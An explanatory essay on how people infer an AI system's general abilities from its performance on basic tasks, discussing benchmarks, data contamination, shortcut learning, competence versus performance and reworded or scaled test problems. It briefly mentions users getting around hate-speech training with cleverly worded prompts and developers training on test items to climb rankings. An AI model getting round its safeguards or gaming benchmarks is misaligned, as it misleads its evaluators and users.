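# Inferring an AI system's underlying capability from early or uneven performance on basic tasks

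## The inference from a basic task to a general ability

People often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by how it handles tasks that most people find easy, such as adding two short numbers, counting the letters in a word or putting a few items in order. Some observers conclude that the system can or cannot reason, depending on whether its answer is right. They are using a basic task, meaning an easy task treated as a sign of something wider, to judge a general ability that nobody has observed directly. In 2024 the journal *Nature* drew this kind of conclusion in a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks.

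The headline drew on Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly survey of the field that compares AI systems with people on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The Stanford team picked one benchmark to represent each of nine tasks and plotted each year's best AI score as a percentage of a human baseline. AI scores passed that baseline in image classification in 2015, in basic reading comprehension in 2017 and in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) in 2021. The report's wording was more guarded than *Nature*'s: AI "beats humans on some tasks, but not on all", with competition-level mathematics and planning among the exceptions.

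Most of the dispute since then concerns language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given some text, a language model computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and computing again. During training, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. Scale means the size of a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Programmers don't write a rule for addition into a language model, so when a model completes "37 + 45 =" with 82, the answer alone doesn't show how the model produced it.

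In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that a benchmark named after a general ability does not necessarily measure that ability. She gave four reasons. The test questions may have been in the training data. The system may have trained on similar questions and matched the new ones to them, without reasoning more generally. It may rely on accidental patterns in the questions. And a good score may not correlate with success outside the test as it does for people.

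Some evidence for these worries already existed. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, described an analysis in which OpenAI's GPT-4 did substantially better on a benchmark's coding problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. A business professor had also given ChatGPT an A+ on an exam question, but when Mitchell asked it about the same concept in different words, its reply was incoherent. The coding comparison is the better evidence, although the same gap would appear if the later problems were harder. Judging what ChatGPT understood from one reworded question would be as hasty as the headline was. Mitchell's argument removes a reason to believe in the ability but doesn't give a reason to think it absent.

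### Four inferences

Arguments from basic tasks take four forms, and people often slide from one to another:

- Success shows the ability. A model adds two numbers correctly, so it can add.
- Failure shows its absence. A model miscounts the r's in "strawberry", so it cannot count, or cannot reason at all.
- Early partial success foretells mastery. A model gets some sums right, so its successors will get all of them right.
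- Strength in one task foretells strength in another. A model solves olympiad problems, so it can surely add.

Inferences from success and from failure are both about the present system. They go from performance (what the system did on particular test items under particular conditions) to capability (what it can reliably do across a range of cases). A tester can check either inference by giving the same system more and better items.

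Mitchell's research group encountered both mistakes in one study. The group used puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. Mitchell reports the results in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote. When AI models produced the right grid from a text version of a puzzle, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models did badly when given pictures, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and got the grid wrong because they misjudged its dimensions. Accuracy therefore overstated their grasp of the puzzles with text and understated it with pictures. A stated rule is only a rough guide to how a model reached its answer, though the group found that the rules almost always matched the grids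 the models produced.

The inference from early partial success is a claim about later systems, so no further test of the present one can settle it. It depends on what more training or greater scale will do. A model that fails most sums may be partway to learning a working procedure, or it may have a trick that gains a few points each time the model is enlarged but never becomes a working procedure. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a small neural network of about 2.5 million parameters on short programs and sums, character by character, and reported 99% accuracy at adding pairs of nine-digit numbers. A reader at the time could reasonably have expected much larger networks to add numbers of any length before long. However, before the network predicted each digit of an answer, the researchers supplied the correct digits that came before it. They wrote that accuracy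 would almost surely have been lower had the network produced whole answers on its own.

People learn arithmetic before advanced mathematics, so a person who is good at advanced mathematics can be expected to add reliably. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-rithmetic* that language models have won medals at international mathematics competitions while remaining unreliable at adding two numbers. They asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from one digit to a hundred, giving only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, except in a version of Gemini that could run code, and most of the models already made a noticeable share of errors at twenty digits. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result shows that a system's success at a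 harder task doesn't guarantee that it can do an easier one.

### Shortcuts and contamination

A task family is all the problems that one rule governs, at every size and in every equivalent wording. A shortcut is a way of getting test items right that does not work across the whole family. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures well as long as they kept this arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Rules based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels would all have fitted the original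 pictures, and no number of further pictures of the same kind could have distinguished between these rules.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. In an older case, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and an official inquiry in 1904 accepted the ability as real. As Mitchell recounts, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood where the horse could not see his face. Hans had been reading small changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop tapping. More sums from the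 same questioners, however many, would have kept supporting the wrong explanation.

Data contamination is the presence of test items in a system's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases and translations of the items as well as exact copies. The items enter the training data when developers collect web pages that contain the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching material that work through its questions. Some developers also include them on purpose to climb a ranking. Contamination weakens the inference from success to ability as a leaked exam paper does, a comparison that *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) develops. After a leak, memorising the answers and learning the material explain a good mark equally well, and only different questions on the same material can separate the two explanations.

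Test examples often appear in a model's training data, though the highest reported rates of this contamination apply only to some benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that the developers of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated, and that a later analysis found levels of up to 91.8% on popular multilingual benchmarks. Overlap with the training data does not prove that a model reproduced an answer from memory, but testers can rarely rule this out. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a review of 55 studies concluded that no existing method reliably detects contamination across its different types. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and that memorised fragments or closely related material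 can also spoil a result.

Testing a system on new questions prevents contamination, but the system can still pass by using a shortcut. The network in the star and moon experiment passed using the wrong rule, even though the test pictures were not in its training data.

### Addition, worked through

Addition is a convenient running example because its rule is exact, anyone can check an answer, and a tester can generate as many new problems as needed. Suppose a language model adds correctly and an observer considers two explanations. Either the model has a general procedure that works through the digits and carries where necessary, or it recalls sums it saw in training. The observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of 0.5.

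Bayes' rule gives how much a test result should shift that belief. The new probability of each explanation is its starting probability times the probability of the result if that explanation were true, divided by the sum of these products for both explanations. If a model with the procedure would pass a test of two-digit sums with probability 0.95, and a model that relies on recall would pass with probability 0.80, then a pass raises the probability of the procedure from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80), or 0.54, so the observer learns almost nothing. The table applies the same calculation to other results, starting from even odds each time. All the probabilities are invented to show the structure of the inference.

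| Result | Probability if the model has a procedure | Probability if it relies on recall | Belief in the procedure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes two-digit sums | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Passes random twelve-digit sums | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Fails random twelve-digit sums | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Fails them without working space | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

The ratio between the two middle columns determines how much a result changes belief. Two-digit numbers form only 8,100 ordered pairs, and a training text of a trillion tokens could easily contain most of them with their answers, so a model that relies on recall is nearly as likely to pass as one that uses the procedure. Twelve-digit numbers form about 8 × 10²³ pairs, so almost any random draw will be new to the model, and recall should fail. Random selection matters as much as length. If the tester had taken the twelve-digit sums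 from a published list in the model's training data, a model relying on recall might pass with probability 0.85, and a pass would raise belief in the procedure only to 0.51.

The last row adds an auxiliary factor, something outside the tested ability that affects the score. Here the factor is working space, the chance to write out intermediate steps before answering. If a model that has the procedure would pass only 40% of the time without working space, a failure is weak evidence that the procedure is missing. A pass is still strong evidence that the model has the procedure, because recall would almost never produce one, and belief that the model has it rises to 0.98.

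Measured scores on arithmetic tests vary with the length of the problems and the working space a model has. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model scored between 97.7% and 99.6% on two-digit problems in a test of carrying but did worse at four and six digits, a difficulty that the two-digit scores did not reveal. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, scored 76.6% on an addition test and 14.2% on multiplication. At the maximum setting, which gave it more working space, it scored 98.4% and 97.8%. Someone who saw only the 14.2% would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 could not multiply.

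Two explanations are too few for a real model, and Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the explanations it is given. Zaremba and Sutskever worried in 2014 that their network might have memorised all the two-digit sums and split longer problems into two-digit pieces, without carrying between them. On random twelve-digit sums, this method would get the whole answer right about 3% of the time, because there is almost always a carry across at least one of the five joins between pieces. It would still get roughly three quarters of the individual digits right, so a tester who gave credit for each digit could mistake it for an imperfect version of the real addition procedure.

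Researchers still disagree about which explanation fits language models. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that earlier studies support both generalisation and something like a lookup table, while *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts a step-by-step method with carries and a collection of rules of thumb, each tied to particular number patterns. Wrong answers can help to distinguish between these explanations. Bie and colleagues found that many errors occurred where a column summed to exactly 9 or 10, and the model either carried when it should not have or failed to carry when it should. These errors were largely independent of each other, so if the chance of an error at each such column is p, the model gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2%, it would get a problem with ten such columns right about 82% of the time and one with forty about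 45% of the time. It would therefore fail most of the longer sums, and a tester who marked only whole answers could wrongly conclude that it had no procedure.

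## Theories of what a capability is

If a model gets most short sums right and most long ones wrong, two people who agree about all of its scores may still disagree about whether it can add, because they mean different things by "can". Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what it takes for a person to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt one of the philosophers' answers to language models.

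### Success if the model tries

On the conditional analysis of ability, a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. A sleeping pianist can play the piano in this sense, but someone who hits the right keys once by luck cannot. Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers use a simpler definition, on which a model can do a task if it reliably gets it right under some set of conditions. This definition allows for a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, but it doesn't exclude success by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding anything. A model that could not add would get a perfect score if the tester gave away the answer in every prompt.

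Their own definition therefore includes a condition about trying. The tester first fixes what counts as doing the task, for example giving the correct sum for pairs of two-digit numbers. The model has the capability if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct across the test items whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was trying to do the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing each token and any other software around the model.

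Harding and Sharadin replace trying with a test that doesn't assume a model has intentions. The model's output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but should still be 57 when the question asks for "the sum of" the two numbers. The model that follows the order to output 57 fails this test because its answer doesn't change with the numbers. A wrong answer can still pass. If a model never carried, its answers would change with the digits but not with the wording, so it would count as trying to add and failing.

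To evaluate a model, the tester runs many items under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs on which the model was not trying, and checks how often the rest are correct. Unlike a plain score, this method separates training's effect on how often the model tries from its effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. For instance, developers train chatbots on human ratings to stop them from producing hate speech, but users can often get around the training with a cleverly worded prompt. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such training mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves the ability in place.

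The definition works poorly for a model that never tries. If training worked so well that no prompt could make a model produce hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability, but it might still succeed if it tried. Philosophers raised the same objection to the analysis of human ability decades ago. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt one repair, which is to require that some action realistically available to the model would lead to success.

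Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test also cannot distinguish between two methods that always give the same outputs. A model that had memorised every two-digit sum would change its answer when 23 became 24 and keep it when the wording changed, just as a model that calculated the sums would. They accept this consequence in a parallel case, where someone who had memorised every Ming vase in existence could fairly be said to be able to detect forgeries. By that reasoning, the model that memorised the sums can add two-digit numbers, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it can add in general.

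A capability claim also has to specify which system it is about. Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be its parameters and architecture, and treat anything else as a background condition unless testers hold it fixed in every evaluation. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini that could run code, and it kept adding long numbers correctly. Its score shows that the network and the code tool together can add, but not whether the network can add alone.

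### How reliable is reliable enough

Harding and Sharadin note that how often a model must succeed to count as reliable depends on the capability, since a single instance of hate speech may be a concern, but nobody would credit a model with addition for one correct sum. They do not specify a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change whether the same data count as showing that a model has a capability.

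METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. It also reports an 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. By these estimates, it can do tasks that take a person two hours if the standard is 50% success, but not if it is 80%.

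The scale has no clear point where the ability begins. METR fits a curve on which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. The two published horizons imply a factor of about 1.5, and on the same curve the horizon at 90% success would be about seven minutes. A 50% success rate can also mean either that the model completes every task of that length on half of its attempts, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others. Trying again would help only in the first case.

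METR has since revised its tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

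### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what someone does when using it. English speakers lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. If they don't know Mandarin, their failure to understand a Mandarin sentence may look the same to an observer, but it happens because they lack the knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, which psychologists who study infants and animals routinely use.

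When researchers showed infants one object resting on a surface and another that seemed to float, the infants looked longer at the floating one, as if it surprised them. Yet infants drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. Firestone infers that they know about gravity but lack the hand control to show it when they handle toys.

He proposes three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fair, each drawn from research on image recognition:

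- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. When researchers made the networks view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle" or a "bagel", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the network's labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
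- Fit the task to each. People's recognition of a picture collapses suddenly once a cropped piece of it becomes too small, while a network's accuracy seemed to decline gradually. The researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit the network, its accuracy collapsed suddenly as well.

Firestone doesn't expect every study to do all of this, but he asks anyone who infers a deep difference from a machine's failure to consider first whether a more superficial limit explains it. His cases all come from image-recognition networks, so language model researchers can learn from them what to check for, but not what they will find.

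### Why failure need not show absence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, make the corresponding argument about language models. To avoid talk of what a model knows, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour meets the standard in an experiment. Their argument then runs as follows:

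1. Performance and competence can come apart in both directions. A student who cheats passes without understanding the subject, and a student who panics fails despite understanding it.
2. Researchers who study language models usually allow for only one of these. They warn that a success may have come from a shortcut, but they take failures at face value.
3. Factors outside the tested ability do lower the scores of language models.
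4. A failure is therefore good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the tester has reason to think that no such factor caused it.

Few would dispute the first premise. Millière and Rathkopf don't count studies to support the second, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because failures would need checking even if most researchers already did this. Only the third premise needs evidence, and they describe three kinds of auxiliary factor.

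A model can have an ability and still do badly on a test of it. One cause is that the test demands something beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a tester can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two. Models often do better by the second method, because the question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar. Another cause is a lack of working space. Most language models do a fixed amount of computation for each token, so they can do more only by writing more. The last cause is interference, where another process in the network disrupts a general procedure. In some small networks trained on a form of addition, memorised answers kept lowering the scores for a time after a general procedure had formed.

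The argument shows that a model can fail at a task despite having the underlying ability. It provides no estimate of how often this happens, and no reason to think a model has the ability when it fails and nobody has identified a factor that might explain the failure.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it gets its answers in a different way from people. This bias affects how people interpret a model's successes. If a model correctly adds numbers of any length by a method that no person uses, they argue that it can add, because what matters is whether the method is general. On their view, a lookup table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, since it cannot answer a sum outside the table. Harding and Sharadin would say that a complete table of two-digit sums is capable of two-digit addition,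 but the two views are closer than they seem, because such a table still cannot add three-digit numbers.

Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they object to treating every feature of the human version as a requirement. A critic could reply that the human way is the only standard available, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learned from text that people wrote. But if the definition of addition included how human brains carry it out, we could conclude without any experiment that no computer can add.

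Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, says that critics often judge machines against an inflated picture of human ability. He calls this habit, which also affects judgments of animals, anthropofabulation. In some comparisons of apes with children, for example, the children sat on the lap of someone they knew while the chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen.

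Critics of neural networks complain that these systems need far more examples than people do. Buckner replies that we usually undercount the examples people learn from. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 separate images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, which we would normally count as one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner puts the total in the tens of thousands. This estimate is rough, because nobody knows which views should count as separate examples. It also doesn't close every gap. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while by Buckner's own figures its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life.

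Bie and colleagues in effect asked their models to add hundred-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Very few people could do this in their heads, so the models' errors do not show that they add worse than people under the same conditions. The errors do show that the models are unreliable on long sums when they can't write out the steps, which is what someone using them that way needs to know.

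### Whether any failure could count

If a tester can blame every failure on an auxiliary factor, no result could show that a model lacks an ability, and the claim that it has one would predict nothing. Harding and Sharadin's definition seems to make this worse, because it requires success under only some set of conditions, and nobody can try every possible prompt.

The best reply is that an excuse for a failure can itself be tested. If a model failed to add because it had no working space, it should succeed when it gets some. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a failure without working space left the probability that the model has the procedure at 0.38. If the tester allows working space and the model fails again, that probability drops to about 0.09, assuming that any model that fails with working space would also fail without it. Further excuses remain possible, but each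 one that fails its test makes the next less believable.

Comparative psychologists have concluded that an animal lacks a capacity after removing an obstacle to its performance and seeing it still fail. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but they might have the capacity for language and lack a suitable vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who grew up with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers it safer after this to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

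Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks of a common design, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone argues that an unfair comparison does not explain this gap. People did better, so human limits could not be the cause. Both sides chose between the same two answers, and the shapes were not designed to suit people. He concludes that these networks lacked the ability, but he limits the conclusion to networks of that design because others might still succeed.

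The problem is harder when researchers disagree about whether a demand is auxiliary at all. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that language models got worse at analogies between strings of letters when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require the solver to count positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a program to help them. Giving a model such a program can test whether counting caused the failure, but not whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't help to explain its successes. Applying this criterion requires looking inside the model, which researchers can't yet do in enough detail for most abilities.

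Even with a well-supported excuse for a model's failure, one can still claim only that the model has the ability under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin distinguish this general ability from the ability to do a task in the setting where people will use the model. If a model adds correctly only with a prompt that its users never write, it has the general ability but is useless to them for addition.

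### What a test score measures

People agree on what addition is but not on what reasoning is. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s because they too test abilities that nobody can observe directly.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain what a benchmark score can show. A score is an average over the test items. It estimates how well the model would do on new items from the same source if the test items played no part in building the model, the testers drew them independently from that source, and there are enough of them. For example, a model that gets 90 out of 100 random two-digit sums right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. This estimate applies only to two-digit sums. Researchers need additional assumptions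 to draw conclusions about arithmetic in general, and more still to extend those conclusions to reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state these assumptions, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow their conclusions where the evidence is weak.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) examines the assumptions needed to use a word like "reasoning" and compares three theories of validity. On the causal theory, a test is valid only if the ability really exists in whoever takes the test and differences in the ability cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for language models, because researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms only for narrow behaviours such as addition. On the inferential theory, a test is valid if the evidence supports the conclusions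 that people draw from its scores, but this does little to explain what reasoning is.

He prefers a theory that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. In their theory, an ability gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of predicted relations with other abilities and with test results. For example, psychologists expect people who reason well to have good working memory, but they expect reasoning to be largely independent of emotional intelligence. Someone who says that a model can reason is therefore predicting a whole pattern of scores.

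Freiesleben turns this into a procedure. Researchers first write down the network. He suggests starting from an established theory of human abilities in which reasoning is made up of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism. They build a test for each narrow task and check that it agrees with other tests of the same task. They then combine the results into a reasoning score, compute it for many models, and check whether it correlates with the scores it should be related to and is independent of the others. Some studies have reported very high reasoning scores alongside very low working memory scores in language models, which would conflict with the network. On this view, a correct sum or a miscounted letter is a single observation about one narrow task and therefore very weak evidence about reasoning.

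One objection is that a network based on people may not apply to machines. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than it does in people. He starts from the human network because people who hear that a model can reason will expect what normally comes with reasoning in a person, and the network makes those expectations explicit enough to test.

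Freiesleben's account also brings back the problem of excuses. When the scores conflict with the network, either the tests are bad or the network is wrong, and the scores alone don't show which. He advises researchers to doubt the tests first because AI benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable today, but a researcher could use the same advice to protect a favourite theory indefinitely. Researchers could reduce this risk by saying in advance which missing relations would make them withdraw the claim that a model can reason.

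Most benchmarks fall well short of this standard. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

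These figures depend on expert judgement, usually from one expert per article. When two experts read the same article, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. An article that presents no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, but readers can't tell whether it does.

*Measuring what Matters* examines one popular benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems, and its creators presented it as a way to probe informal reasoning. The paper judges it a generally valid test of school mathematics but asks for more care when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. What a score shows can also depend on the numbers in the problems. The AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems now serve as an AI benchmark,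 does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could score well on it and still fail when the same problems contain larger numbers.

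## Tests that vary a basic task while the required skill stays the same

To tell a general skill from a shortcut or a memorised answer, researchers can write a program that generates any number of problems that follow one rule, vary their size and wording, and check whether a system answers all of them correctly. For addition, the program could use numbers of every length up to a hundred digits and ask for each sum in two ways, such as "37 + 45" and "the sum of 37 and 45". A model that relies on a shortcut should fail on some of the problems if their range is wide enough.

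These tests assume that changing the task doesn't change the skill it requires. Adding longer numbers takes more carrying and produces longer answers, so a model may know how to add and still fail. Most disputes about such tests concern a change that mattered in a way the testers didn't intend.

### Word problems and puzzles

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Fodor (2025) reports in *Line Goes Up?* that this lowered models' scores by 1 to 9 percentage points. Adding a statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65 points, and by 17 points for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

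The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example of an arithmetic problem with an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190, but a solver who subtracts them gets 185.

The small drop is hard to interpret because some models may have memorised the published problems, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The larger drop can't come from harder arithmetic, since the correct calculation is the same with or without the extra statement. However, nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so a solver used to such problems might assume that the five small kiwis matter too. The result shows that the models relied on this expectation when they should have checked it.

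Several of the same researchers then varied problem size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules are the same for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

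The study compared reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before they answer, with standard versions of the same models. On small puzzles, the standard versions did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. The reasoning models wrote fewer intermediate steps near the puzzle size at which they began to fail, although they were mostly far below their length limits. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

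Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models failed mostly because the answers had to be so long. At about ten tokens per move, the 12-disk solution fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, yet most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen had first calculated that far fewer disks would fit. After correcting this, he argued that models stop early to keep their answers short, and cited a replication in which a model wrote that it was stopping for this reason.

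Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper that the first error usually came early, at around move 40 of the 255 moves needed for eight disks. Counting how many failed lists contained an illegal move and how many were correct until they broke off would show how many of the failures Lawsen's explanation accounts for.

Small random slips do not explain the pattern either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the reasoning models, solved the five-disk puzzle almost perfectly. If it got all 31 moves right 95% of the time and its error rate per move stayed the same, it would get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right about 66% of the time. But almost none of its solutions for eight or more disks were correct. Its error rate per move must therefore have risen with the size of the puzzle, which would not happen if it were following the same procedure equally well at every size.

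Lawsen was right about another of the puzzles, River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that a boat that holds three can take at most five pairs across, while a boat that holds four or more can take any number. The original study used a boat for three with six or more pairs and counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures.

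Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula by which three pairs and a boat can be arranged across the two banks in only 2⁷, or 128, ways, including those that break the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle but could list over a hundred correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, the models' success depended partly on how familiar a puzzle was, as one would expect if they had learned particular puzzles better than they had learned to plan.

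Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could produce the procedure, possibly from memory, since Tower of Hanoi programs are common in teaching material. They could not reliably carry it out by writing hundreds of moves. A model that can run its own programs can therefore solve the puzzle at sizes where it would otherwise fail, as with the version of Gemini that used code to add long numbers.

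The models in this dispute all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of what current models can do. The dispute still shows why test designers need to confirm that every puzzle can be solved, since no one noticed the impossible ones until outsiders checked them.

### Ordering people in a line

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) varies both the size and the wording of a much easier task. A program puts named people in a random order and writes a sentence about each neighbouring pair, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". It then shuffles the sentences and asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends of the line. The right answer is yes half of the time.

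For each problem, the program also writes an equivalent version. It reverses some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles the sentences again. The people's order, the question and the right answer stay the same. Jiang and Zhai generated 200 such pairs at each of nine sizes, doubling from 4 people to 1,024.

They call their approach competence-based evaluation. A model meets their condition for competence only if it answers both versions correctly at every size. For each size, they therefore report the shares of pairs where the model got both versions right, both wrong, and only one right. Average accuracy equals the first share plus half of the third, so two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they get both versions right.

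OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 97.0% of the pairs with four people. With 1,024 people, it answered 77.5% of the original versions and 68.5% of the reworded versions correctly. It got both right in 56.8% of these pairs, only one right in 32.7%, and both wrong in about 10.5%. If its answers to the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 53% of pairs, so at this size a correct answer to one version was little evidence that the model would answer the other correctly.

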